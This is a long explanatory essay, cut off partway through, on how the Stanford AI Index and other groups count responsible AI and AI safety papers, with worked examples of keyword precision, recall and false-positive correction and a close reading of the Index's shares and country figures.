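# Measuring responsible AI progress by counting ethical frameworks, safety papers and explainability research

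## What responsible AI indices measure and why they count documents

Responsible AI refers to the practices and rules for making artificial intelligence systems safe, fair, private, transparent and accountable. Several organizations publish indices of it, which are regular reports with numbers that readers can compare across years or countries. One of the best known is the AI Index, a yearly report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Much of its evidence on responsible AI has consisted of counts of conference papers on fairness or safety, documents that set out ethical principles, and reported accidents and abuses.

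Whether growth in those counts is progress depends on how the documents affect working systems.

### The Stanford AI Index

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project that the AI researcher Eric Horvitz set up and endowed with Mary Horvitz. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, AI100's faculty director, Russ Altman, said the study needed a "more continuous set of collected metrics" to accompany its regular reviews. The first AI Index appeared in 2017. The ninth, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026, with Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault as co-chairs.

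From the start, the AI Index had two main kinds of data. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated the "how much" of the field, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from the "how good", such as how well computers understand images. A year later, the AI Index (2018) described its mission as "tracking volumetric and technical progress on an ongoing basis". Both kinds of data were available for the abilities of AI systems, because researchers had long competed on shared tests with published scores. For AI ethics, there was plenty of "how much" data but very little "how good" data, and the Index's coverage of ethics still reflects this.

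In Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the latest edition, the term covers practices and governance mechanisms for ensuring that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and perform as intended. The chapter breaks this into fourteen dimensions, arranged in three layers:

- **Core function and behaviors** are nine properties that a system should have: validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness, transparency, explainability (giving people an understandable and accurate account of why a system produced an output), respect for human autonomy, environmental sustainability, and factuality.
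- **System integrity and risk controls** are security, safety and robustness.
- **Governance, accountability and enforcement** takes in accountability and human oversight, including people's ability to challenge a decision.

Each dimension has a definition, an invented example and a list of reference documents, including the European Union's ethics guidelines and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. So the concept itself relies on the kind of documents that others in the field count.

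### From a grant to a loan decision

The chapter's example for fairness is a bank that audits its credit-scoring models for gaps in approval and error rates between demographic groups, and corrects any it finds before launch. Suppose the correction comes from research. A foundation pays three computer scientists for a year; the money and their time are inputs. They devise a way to train a scoring model so that it wrongly refuses fewer applicants from a disadvantaged group, and a conference accepts their paper. The paper is an output, meaning something produced. A lender reads it and builds the method into its scoring system, which is adoption. If the lender then turns away fewer creditworthy people from that group, that is an outcome, meaning a change in systems or in the harm they do.

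A paper count rises by one when the conference accepts the paper, regardless of what happens to the method afterward. The lender may never hear of the method, may drop it because the model's accuracy falls too far, or may adopt it and find that it does little for its own customers. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data. Adjusting the training for fairness helped only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance, and it lowered the scores for explainability and robustness on all four. The experiment used facial data rather than loan data, but it shows that a method that works on the data in its own paper can fail on someone else's.

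Outcomes can also improve without any new papers. A bank can cut its wrongful refusals by dropping a bad data field or hiring a stricter auditor, and the document count will stay the same.

### Indicators, proxies and counting errors

Nobody can directly observe how fair the world's AI systems are, so anyone who wants to track their fairness needs a proxy, an indicator that stands in for what can't be observed. In *Responsible AI*, Anka Reuel (2024) charted how many papers mention certain well-known tests, such as TruthfulQA, which scores how truthfully a language model answers questions. In 2023, 369 papers mentioned TruthfulQA. Reuel used these mentions as a proxy for a test's salience, roughly how much attention researchers pay to it. The count supports that modest claim, but it would be poor evidence that language models had become more truthful.

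Those two uses differ in construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what its users say it measures. Validity depends on the claim a number is used to support, so it makes little sense to call paper counts valid or invalid in general.

One way to check an indicator's validity is to compare it with other measures of the same thing. Some tests of bias in language models examine the model alone, for instance whether it prefers sentences that contain stereotypes. Others examine its performance in use, such as a difference in accuracy between groups of people. Helen Ngo (2023), in *Technical AI Ethics*, notes earlier work in which scores from these two approaches did not reliably correlate. A lender that screened applications with a language model could therefore choose one with an excellent stereotype score and still treat one group worse. If two direct tests of bias can give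 conflicting results, a count of papers about bias needs much more evidence before it can be used as a measure of fairness.

Counting also introduces errors, because someone has to decide which documents belong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers at a conference are about fairness. A keyword search finds 60 of them and wrongly includes 20 others.

- **Precision** is the fraction of selected items that belong in the category: 60/80, or 75%.
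- **Recall** is the fraction of items belonging in the category that the search selects: 60/100, or 60%.
- **The false positive rate** is the fraction of items outside the category that the search selects by mistake: 20/900, or about 2.2%.

The false positive rate looks tiny, yet a quarter of the selected papers are wrong. This happens whenever the category is small compared with everything outside it. Precision and recall together fix how far the count strays from the truth:

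count = true number × recall ÷ precision

Here that gives a count of 100 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. A count can be too low every year and still show the trend correctly, as long as the ratio of recall to precision stays constant. If the ratio changes, the trend will be wrong. For example, if researchers start putting the word "fairness" in their titles, and recall rises from 60% to 90% while precision stays at 75%, the count rises by half, from 80 to 120, even though the number of papers on the subject hasn't changed.

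Real keyword lists have both faults. Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luis Lamb searched paper titles for 28 terms, including "Law", "Fool" and "Secure", for the ethics chapter of the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI's *Ethical Challenges of AI Applications* (2021). Their sample included robotics conferences, where "Law" could also match a paper on a control law, the formula that steers a machine, and such matches lower precision. The list also lowers recall because it omits "fairness", "safety", "transparency" and "explainability". The search would have missed the paper behind the lender's method unless its title contained another word on the list.

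### From AI ethics to responsible AI

People have long complained about the shortage of better data. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* has a chapter on societal considerations that tallies the topics in 59 sets of ethical principles and breaks down a year's news coverage. The chapter closes with open questions, including how to generate standardized data on AI uses that affect fairness and human rights.

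In 2021, Stanford HAI wrote that the Index's team was "surprised to discover how little data there is on this topic". The team mostly found things it could count: principle documents, ethics words in paper titles, news stories, and ethics teaching at the 18 of 73 surveyed universities that responded. It singled out only one measurement of actual systems, a NIST study of bias in facial recognition, which appeared in a different chapter.

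The chapter was renamed "Technical AI Ethics" for the 2022 and 2023 editions. Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2022) emphasized bias and fairness metrics that researchers had adopted, tracking them alongside technical performance. One chart shows how likely language models of different sizes were to continue a prompt with toxic text. This was a step toward measuring outcomes, though only in the laboratory. Both editions also continued the practice of counting by charting the number of fairness and bias metrics. Ngo put the figure for 2022 at 19. Having more of these metrics may well help reduce bias, but they are still research outputs.

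The chapter got its present name in 2024, when Reuel organized it around privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. In *Responsible AI*, Reuel (2025) placed sections on incidents and benchmarks, companies, academia and policymaking before those on individual dimensions. The 2026 edition keeps roughly the same structure and adds dimensions, including human autonomy, environmental sustainability and human oversight.

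The counting methods have changed, so the numbers don't form one consistent series. The count covered titles with an ethics word in 2021 and responsible AI papers in 2026, and the incident figures switched databases between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The definition of responsible AI now also includes accountability, environmental sustainability and human oversight, but these have no paper count of their own because the 2026 chapter sorts papers into the same four areas as in 2024.

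### The evidence in the 2026 chapter

Stanford HAI arranges the chapter by theme. Sorted by place in the chain from input to outcome, its evidence looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | What goes into it | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Accepted papers that match keywords at six conferences | Output |
| Government activity | Readiness assessments, support for international initiatives, new AI safety institutes | Output |
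| Country scores | Laws, government programs and the work of civil society | Output, some adoption |
| Company survey | Managers' answers about policies, budgets and responsibilities | Adoption |
| Benchmark reporting | Which safety and fairness tests developers publish results for | Adoption |
| Transparency scores | What developers disclose about their models | Adoption |
| Test results and experiments | How models behave under test | Outcome, mostly in the laboratory |
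| Incident databases | Reports of harm or near harm | Outcome, as far as reports reach |

The survey's adoption figures are self-reported by companies and easy to misread. The chapter's highlights give 17% as the growth in AI-specific governance roles, but in the survey 17% is the share of organizations where people in such roles had primary responsibility for AI governance in 2025, up from 14% in 2024.

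No series in the chapter would show the lender's improvement, not even those in the outcome rows. An incident database would include the lender only if somebody reported that it had treated an applicant badly, and it would not record the lender's fair decisions. The test results cover particular models on particular tasks, and none of them tracks credit decisions.

### Why counts fill the gap

Stanford HAI writes that for fairness, privacy and explainability, "the standardized data needed to track progress over time does ...". One reason is that a fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may not apply to a clinical diagnosis, so a universal score is hard to devise. Another is incomplete reporting by developers. Almost all the leading developers publish results on general capability tests, but most responsible AI test results are missing for the seven models the chapter compares. Only Anthropic's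 Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of these tests. Stanford HAI adds that the companies do run internal evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare.

Even a test with a public leaderboard may not yield a usable time series. Vectara, an AI company, scores how often language models introduce false information when they summarize news articles. The top models on its leaderboard had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 edition of the Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. The two lists contain different models, so the higher rates don't show that models got worse. On HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and the tests may be too coarse to separate them.

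Documents are much easier to count. They are dated and publicly archived, and a small team can search them for a list of keywords. By contrast, the Global Index on Responsible AI, which supplies the 2026 chapter's country scores, needed 138 researchers in 138 countries to complete a survey of 1,862 questions, and its scores still rest on answers from the winter of 2023–24. Another team searching the same proceedings for the same keywords should also get the same count.

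The case for counting is also political. Stanford HAI argued in 2021 that policymakers find it easier to manage what they can measure, and called translating qualitative arguments into quantitative data an essential step. That argument seems right but incomplete. A ministry that can measure only outputs may end up managing only those, and funding papers is much easier than getting lenders to use them.

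The main advantage of counts for the Index is probably that they can be made for past years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes "longitudinal tracking" as central to the Index's mission, and for that purpose an indicator with past data is more useful than a better one that starts next year. The title search in the 2021 chapter covered 2000 to 2019 in one pass. The researchers could have added "fairness" to their list and rerun the search for all twenty years, whereas nobody can now audit a credit-scoring model from 2005 that the bank has deleted. Recall may still vary across the years, however, because a list of today's favored terms may miss papers from 2000 that used another name for the same problem.

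## How the Stanford AI Index counts responsible AI papers

The AI Index tracks responsible AI research by counting the papers on the subject that six conferences accept each year. The count was 329 in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI presents the count as a signal of how much attention researchers are giving the subject. The total supports this modest claim fairly well. The shares and country figures that the Index derives from the same papers are much less reliable.

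### From conference papers to a count

Four of the six conferences, AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, are large and cover artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. The other two are smaller and specialized. AIES covers AI, ethics and society, and FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The selection leaves out journals and many other conferences. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warns that its privacy figures are probably too low because some privacy research appears at specialist meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

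Stanford HAI set out the procedure in an appendix to the 2024 edition and repeated it almost word for word in 2025:

1. The team, which Andrew Shi led for both editions, downloads the papers from the conferences' websites or from online repositories.
2. It searches them for 62 keywords in four lists, one for each topic: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security and safety, and transparency and explainability.
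3. People check the matching papers to confirm that they belong in the topic.
4. Each confirmed paper adds one to the total, and one to every topic it belongs to.

If the paper behind the lender's new scoring method contains the phrase "group fairness" and a checker agrees that it is about fairness, it adds one to the fairness count and one to the total. If the method also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's records, the paper adds one to the privacy count too, but it is still counted only once in the total.

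The description omits an important detail, which is whether the search in step 2 covers titles, abstracts or full texts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that NeurIPS first asked authors for "Broader Impacts" statements in 2020. A paper on compressing images might briefly mention data privacy in such a statement. A full-text search would find that paper and the checkers would have to remove it, while a search of abstracts would miss it.

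Checking by hand raises precision by removing papers that don't belong, but it doesn't improve recall, because nobody looks at the papers the search missed.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI kept the same keywords, but people now check only the papers that match the most ambiguous ones. A large language model labels each remaining paper as belonging in the count or not, based on its title and abstract. The appendix doesn't name the model, print the prompt or report how often the model agrees with a human checker.

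The new check probably applies only to the papers from 2025. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are exactly the same in both editions, which would be unlikely if the team had put the older papers through the new process. The 2025 count therefore probably comes from a different procedure than the previous six, and the change could have raised or lowered it. If the model is more lenient than people were, and precision falls from 95% to 90%, the count rises by about 6% with no change in the research. That would be about a third of the 19% growth reported for 2025.

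### What the keywords catch and miss

The four lists haven't changed since 2024, apart from a hyphen in "nondiscrimination". Most entries are predictable, but each list has a few broader ones.

| Topic | Keywords | Typical entries | Entries with a wider reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 16 | group fairness, bias mitigation | justice, discrimination |
| Privacy and data governance | 16 | differential privacy, data protection | data integrity, machine unlearning |
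| Security and safety | 15 | adversarial attack, red teaming | fraud detection, forensic analysis |
| Transparency and explainability | 15 | explainable AI, interpretability | causality, causal reasoning |

"Fraud detection" is the oddest term on the security and safety list. A paper on it typically describes a model that spots stolen credit cards, which uses AI to protect a bank. Stanford HAI, however, defines security and safety as protecting AI systems from threats, limiting their misuse and dealing with their inherent risks. "Threat detection" and "cybersecurity" have the same problem. Human checking may not solve it, because a checker could reasonably decide that a paper on card fraud belongs in a category that lists "fraud detection".

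"Causality" broadens the explainability category in a similar way. Some researchers use causal methods to find out why a model gave a certain output, but many others use them for questions such as how a drug affects blood pressure, and their papers don't explain how an AI system reached a decision. "Discrimination" can also mean telling two classes of things apart in machine learning. "xAI" is short for explainable AI, but it is also the name of the company that makes the Grok models.

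One of the fifteen entries in the security list is "safety", and most of the others concern attacks, defenses and audits. The list omits "alignment", the usual name for research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An alignment paper can still be counted if it also uses "safety" or "red teaming", as many do. "Robustness", "jailbreak", "toxicity", "hallucination" and "accountability" are missing too. The 641 papers counted under this topic in 2025 cover security and safety in a broad sense, and other groups that count AI safety research define the field differently.

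More surprisingly, the published lists also lack "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" as single words, and include them only in longer phrases such as "algorithmic fairness", "data privacy" and "bias detection". Yet in 2026 Stanford HAI gives "bias" as its example of an ambiguous keyword that still needs human checking. Either the team searches for words that it doesn't publish, or it splits the phrases into separate words. Another group trying to reproduce the count from the published lists would have to guess which.

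Small differences in wording can also decide which topic a paper is counted under. "Audits" is in the security list, while "audit" and "auditing" are in the transparency list. If the search matches whole words, a paper about "audits of hiring software" is a candidate for security, and one about "an audit of hiring software" for transparency. If it matches parts of words, the first paper is a candidate for both.

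The two specialist conferences, AIES and FAccT, offer a rough test of how many responsible AI papers the count misses. Nearly every paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society should count as responsible AI in the ordinary sense, but in 2025 the count included only 55% of the papers at AIES and 67% of those at FAccT. The omissions are not necessarily mistakes, because the four topics are narrower than the field. A study of who is liable for a faulty diagnosis, for example, fits none of them, and Stanford HAI says the topics "are not exhaustive". The total of 1,521 is therefore lower than the number of responsible AI papers at the conferences it covers, and the shortfall at AIES is large.

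### The title search of 2021

The 2021 edition of the Index used a simpler method from Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), which searches paper titles for ethics words. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* used this method to study how prominent ethics had been in leading AI, machine learning and robotics venues over a long period.

The analysis compared three lists of keywords: classical AI terms such as "logic" and "planning", fashionable ones such as "deep learning", and the 28 ethics terms. A paper counted toward a list if its title contained at least one term from it, so a paper could count toward all three.

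The ethics terms reflected the concerns of the time. According to Stanford HAI, they came from a World Economic Forum article on ethical issues in AI, a paper about teaching ethics in AI courses, a Royal Society report on machine learning, and the topics on which the first AIES conference invited papers. The first three date from 2016 and 2017. That explains why the terms included "unemployment", "workforce" and "sentience", none of which is in the present lists. "Fool", "fooled" and "fooling" were probably included because of a popular line of research on tricking image classifiers, which the Index would now file under security.

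For 2019, the search found 70 titles, while the present method gives 329. The two have only AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS in common. The older charts also include IJCAI, another general AI conference, and the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS, but not AIES or FAccT. Changing the method multiplies the 2019 figure by 4.7, which is slightly more than the present series grew over the following six years.

Anyone can rerun the older method and get the same answer, because Prates and colleagues put their code and data online and the rule leaves no room for judgment. A word in the title is also decent evidence that a paper is mainly about that subject. But the method has low recall, because most authors don't mention an ethical concern in the title.

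The 2021 edition had two charts made from this search. One showed the number of matching titles rising steeply after 2015. The other showed the average number of matches per paper, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* acknowledges "remains low over the years". The present series shows the same pattern.

### The totals and the four topics

These are the figures for all seven years. The topic columns for 2019 to 2024 come from charts in the 2025 edition, and the last row comes from the 2026 edition.

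| Year | All papers | Privacy | Fairness | Explainability | Security and safety | Sum of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 39 | 57 | 89 | 162 | 347 |
| 2020 | 489 | 124 | 98 | 134 | 168 | 524 |
| 2021 | 644 | 150 | 150 | 189 | 215 | 704 |
| 2022 | 696 | 92 | 169 | 231 | 285 | 777 |
| 2023 | 992 | 213 | 212 | 393 | 276 | 1,094 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 186 | 408 | 355 | 521 | 1,470 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 248 | 462 | 405 | 641 | 1,756 |

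The total grew 4.6-fold in six years, or about 29% a year on average. Annual growth ranged from 8% in 2022 to 49% in 2020.

The topic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the number of papers, because under step 4 of the procedure a paper appears in the column for each of its topics. A paper with two topics adds one extra entry, a paper with three adds two, and a paper with all four adds three, so between 79 and 235 papers have more than one topic.

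This overlap has grown. The sum of the topic counts exceeded the number of papers by 5% in 2019 and by 15% in 2025. Researchers may be combining topics more often, or checkers may have become more willing to assign a second one. Adding up the topic counts therefore gives 5.1-fold growth, while the number of papers grew 4.6-fold.

Security and safety was the largest area of this research in 2019 and in every year since except 2023. Stanford HAI writes that it has become the "largest and fastest growing area", but privacy grew faster between 2024 and 2025, by 33% against 23%. Since 2019, security and safety has had the slowest growth of the four areas, at 4.0-fold, against 8.1-fold for fairness. It has added the most papers over that period, as Stanford HAI also points out, but it started with the most.

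The topic counts jump about far more than the total does. Privacy fell by 39% in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and then fell again. (Stanford HAI gives that last fall as 14.5%. From 213 to 186 is 12.7%; dividing the difference by the later figure gives 14.5%.) Much of this comes from one conference, NeurIPS:

| NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
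| Privacy | 32 | 97 | 105 | 48 | 160 | 71 |
| Security and safety | 71 | 24 | 43 | 152 | 88 | 177 |

The number of NeurIPS papers counted under privacy more than tripled in one year and fell by more than half in the next, but research on privacy probably did not change that much. Privacy and security counts moved in opposite directions in four of the five year-to-year changes, and in 2024 one lost 89 papers while the other gained 89. This could be because many papers fit both categories, such as those on attacks that extract personal data from a model, and checkers put them under privacy in some years and security in others. The pattern could also be chance, since two unrelated series that are equally likely to rise or fall would move in opposite directions in at least four of five changes about 19% of the time.

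Either way, a 20% or 30% change in one topic in a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The total is steadier, because moving a paper between topics doesn't change it.

### More papers, but not a larger share

AI conferences have grown enormously, so the number of papers on almost any subject is likely to rise even if the subject's share of the program stays the same. If a conference accepts 1,000 papers and 8% of them are on responsible AI, it has 80 responsible AI papers. If it grows to 4,600 papers and the share stays at 8%, that count rises 4.6-fold, to 368.

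Stanford HAI reports that the share at each of the four general conferences was about 8% in 2025 and "has remained flat since 2019", apart from a fall at AAAI. The figures in the two latest editions don't support this. A dash marks a share missing from both editions.

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| NeurIPS | 13.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICLR | – | 7.6% | 7.6% |
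| AAAI | – | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| AIES | – | 63.3% | 54.7% |
| FAccT | – | 69.1% | 67.4% |

In 2023, the share at NeurIPS was four times the share at ICML. By 2024, ICML's share had more than doubled and NeurIPS's had fallen by more than a third, leaving them less than one percentage point apart.

The claim is more defensible if it refers to the average across conferences. The mean of the ICML and NeurIPS shares was 8.6% in both 2023 and 2024, and 7.8% in 2025. So the overall share at the general conferences may well have been fairly steady while the shares at individual conferences varied. That would fit the rest of the evidence, but it is a weaker claim than the 2026 edition makes, and two conferences over three years can't establish it for the whole period since 2019.

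The reason the individual shares move so much is unclear. ICML and NeurIPS publish similar research by many of the same people, so a fourfold difference between them looks more like a fault in the counting than a difference in interests. Conference websites differ in how much text they offer for download. If the team had only titles for one conference and abstracts for another, the search would find fewer matches for the first. Checkers may also have applied different standards.

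In 2025, the first year of the language-model check, the shares for the four general conferences were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. If uneven checking had been keeping the shares apart, using one model with one standard would bring them closer together. But the conferences may really have converged, as ICML and NeurIPS had already done by 2024 under the old procedure. Running the new check on the 2023 and 2024 papers would show how much of the change comes from the method.

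The number of responsible AI papers rose by 19% between 2024 and 2025, but their share of accepted papers fell at five of the six conferences and barely changed at the sixth, ICLR. The whole rise must therefore come from the conferences accepting more papers.

When the count rose by 29% the year before, Stanford HAI took this to show the "growing importance of RAI [responsible AI] within the AI research community". But importance within the community depends on responsible AI's share of research, which the count alone can't show. The count is more useful for other purposes, such as judging how many new methods a lender could choose from. For that, it matters that there are 1,521 papers instead of 329, regardless of how many papers the same conferences accept on other subjects.

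### The country figures

The Index also breaks the count down by country, and here the numbers changed dramatically between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| | 2024 papers, 2025 edition | 2024 papers, 2026 edition | 2025 papers, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All countries | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

Two changes are puzzling. The figures for 2024 rose from one edition to the next, although the total for that year stayed the same, and China and the United States swapped ranks in 2025.

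A paper by researchers in Beijing and Boston can count once for China and once for the United States. The Index must count some papers more than once, because the counts for the top ten countries in 2025 add up to 1,811, while there were only 1,521 papers. The same was true in the earlier edition, where the top ten counts for 2024 add up to 1,333 and there were 1,278 papers. So a simple switch from counting one country per paper to counting several can't explain the revision. The Index may have changed its rule in a subtler way, for instance from counting each author's main employer to counting every institution an author lists.

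Real change can't explain the revision either, since the 2024 conferences were over and the number of papers stayed the same. The cause must be either the counting rule or the data on authors' affiliations. The US figure rose by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%, so the revision did not simply reassign papers from one country to the other. Filling in missing affiliations or adopting a more generous counting rule would raise both figures.

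The revision may also cover years before 2024. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave the United States 3,158 papers for 2019 to 2024, and the top band on its world map ended at 3,200. Adding the 119 extra papers for 2024 and the 394 for 2025 makes 3,671, but the top band on the new map ends at 3,900. If the mapmakers again rounded the US total up to the next hundred, the new total includes at least 130 more US papers from before 2024 than the 2025 edition counted.

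The reversal in 2025 is much larger than the revision. The US figure halved, from 788 to 394, while the Chinese figure rose 2.5-fold. The US share of all papers counted fell from 62% to 26%, and China's rose from 25% to 53%. A year earlier, Stanford HAI had called the geographic distribution since 2019 "relatively consistent".

Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp, but consistent with" China's lead in AI publications and citations overall. That lead makes it plausible that China would also come first in this count, but it doesn't explain why American researchers would publish half as many responsible AI papers as the year before at conferences that were still growing.

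Swapped labels could explain the figures for the United States and China, but not the changes elsewhere. With the two countries' figures swapped, the United States would have gone from 788 papers to 812 and China from 322 to 394, which would be an unremarkable year. Singapore went from 39 papers in 2024, according to the 2025 edition, to 112 in 2025, according to the next one. Hong Kong, which both editions list separately from China, went from 46 to 98, and India, Japan and the Netherlands dropped out of the top ten. A broad shift toward Chinese-speaking research centers would explain these changes, and so would a new source of affiliation data that covered those centers better.

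The published method doesn't show which of these last two possibilities is correct. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 appendix gives a rule for assigning papers to countries or names the source of the affiliations. China would still be well ahead if the 2025 figures needed the same 20% correction as the 2024 ones, but a change of data source between the two years might explain the reversal. A list of the counted papers, with the affiliations used for each in both editions, would settle the question. Until such a list is available, the 2025 ranking is weak evidence that China has overtaken the United States in this research, and any country ranking that uses these figures will have the same problem.

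## Why different counts of AI safety research disagree

Other groups' counts of research on AI safety, or on the wider subject of trustworthy AI, range from 2% to 14% of AI papers. The highest figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) searched 2.3 million papers for keywords. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), instead trained a classifier to recognize safety articles, which make up about 2% of AI research according to its *Still a drop in the bucket*. A 2026 blog post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers only three leading conferences, where a language model labeled 4.2% of the papers as safety research.

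| | Papers searched | What counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET keyword study | 2,324,124 AI papers, 2010–2021 | Any of 13 "trustworthy AI" terms in the title or abstract | Keyword match | 322,209 (14%) |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Making AI systems work as intended with few side effects | Trained classifier | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Conference classification | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%) |

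CSET and ETO drew on the same merged collection of scholarly literature, and the periods they covered overlap by four years. The sevenfold gap between their results must therefore come mostly from differences in what they searched for and how they searched.

### What the keywords matched

Probasco and colleagues took their terms from NIST's AI risk framework. They added "trust" and dropped "valid" and "accurate", because nearly every AI paper aims for valid and accurate results. The final list includes safety, security, bias, fairness, privacy, reliability and robustness.

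"The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI" examines whether researchers and policymakers mean the same thing by 13 terms associated with trustworthy AI. (In *The Princess Bride*, Montoya doubts that another character knows what "inconceivable" means.) For each term, the paper compares NIST's definition with the usage in the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in all.

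| Term | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Safety | About half meant the safety of AI systems; the other half used AI to make something else safer |
| Security | About half used AI to solve security problems, and eight mentioned security in passing |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical quantity; the rest meant racial or gender bias |
| Reliability | More than half meant the reliability of AI; about a third used AI to make another system reliable |
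| Resilience | Two-thirds fit NIST's definition; about a third applied AI to other kinds of resilience |
| Privacy | The vast majority fit NIST's definition |

One of the "safety" papers describes an algorithm that detects whether workers are wearing safety helmets. Among the "security" papers are some about monitoring crops, which mention food security as a reason for the work. The technical meanings of "bias" are just as far from discrimination. An inductive bias is an assumption that lets a learning algorithm generalize from its examples, and the "weights and biases" of a neural network are the numbers it adjusts during training. (The study's own summary describes researchers as evenly split between the two senses of "bias", which doesn't match the two-thirds in the detailed findings.)

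Among highly cited papers, a search for "safety" had a precision of roughly 50% and a search for "bias" roughly 35%. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that these papers represent the rest. A random sample might well look different, because the most cited papers that match a term like "safety" probably include many surveys and papers on popular applications. About a third of the 50 safety papers were about autonomous vehicles.

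The two most common terms, reliability and robustness, are also a problem because authors in every part of AI use them to recommend their own methods, with phrases such as "our method produces reliable results". Many papers use the word "reliability", but few conferences treat it as a subject. Probasco and colleagues checked the calls for papers of 11 major AI conferences from 2019 to 2023 and didn't find the word in any of them.

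The 14% is the share of papers that contain certain words, so it is a poor estimate of how much AI research is about trustworthiness. Probasco and colleagues warn readers not to use it that way.

### How false positives flatten a trend

A count with many mistakes could still be useful if it rose and fell with the research. Whether it does depends on the search's false positive rate:

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

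Suppose 2% of all papers are about safety, and a search for them has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The search correctly selects 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% of all papers and mistakenly selects another 0.05 × 98% = 4.9%. The observed share is therefore 6.5%, more than three times the true share.

If the true share doubles to 4%, the correct selections also double, to 3.2%, but the mistakes hardly change, at 0.05 × 96% = 4.8%. The observed share therefore rises by only 23%, to 8.0%, although the true share has doubled.

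A false positive rate of 5% is realistic for a keyword search. If a third of the papers in CSET's 14% were off-topic, they would make up nearly 5% of all AI papers.

The same formula appears wherever people count with imperfect tests. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, uses it to compare two samples and shows that errors multiply the true difference between them by a fixed factor, recall minus the false positive rate. In its example the factor is 0.75, so a true increase of 2 percentage points appears as 1.5. The loss in percentage points is modest, but the growth rate is understated far more, because the 1.5 points are added to a large and nearly constant share of false positives. This effect is stronger for rarer categories.

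A constant search method can still distort a trend, because the ratio of recall to precision changes as the category becomes more or less common. In the example, precision rises from 25% to 40% when the true share doubles, even though the search's error rates stay the same.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

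Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. For the search above, it gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 = 2%, the right answer. However, small errors in the assumed false positive rate change the estimate a lot. Assuming 4% instead of 5% would give 3.3%, and assuming 6% would give 0.7%.

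The error rates therefore have to come from a sample drawn in the same way as the data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with online content, warns that the correction will be off if a team measures its error rates on convenient labeled examples that are easier or harder than the typical item. For a count of papers, drawing the right sample means reading many randomly chosen papers that probably have nothing to do with safety, which is tedious and easy to skip.

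### The Observatory's classifier

ETO tried to avoid the keyword problem by starting from a definition. It counts research as AI safety if the main aim is for AI systems to do their jobs in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This deliberately broad definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and testing where people use a system, and it can include user training.

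The definition would cover the paper behind the lender's new scoring method. ETO uses almost the same case as an example. Unless there is evidence otherwise, its staff assume that the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm don't intend it to discriminate illegally. They therefore treat discrimination as an unwanted side effect, and research on preventing it as safety research.

The exclusions are more surprising:

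- **AI for other safety problems** is out, including crime prevention and the detection of network intrusions. This removes the safety helmets.
- **Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning** is out, although privacy is one of the four topics in the AI Index's paper count.
- **Arguments about what fairness means** are out, while methods for implementing one specific idea of fairness are in.
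- **Surveys of AI safety researchers, research agendas and most policy research** are out because they don't directly make a system safer.

ETO couldn't read millions of articles, so it used weak supervision, a technique that replaces most hand-labeling with many rough rules. ETO's *Documentation* describes the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be about AI safety and labeled each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them again and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.
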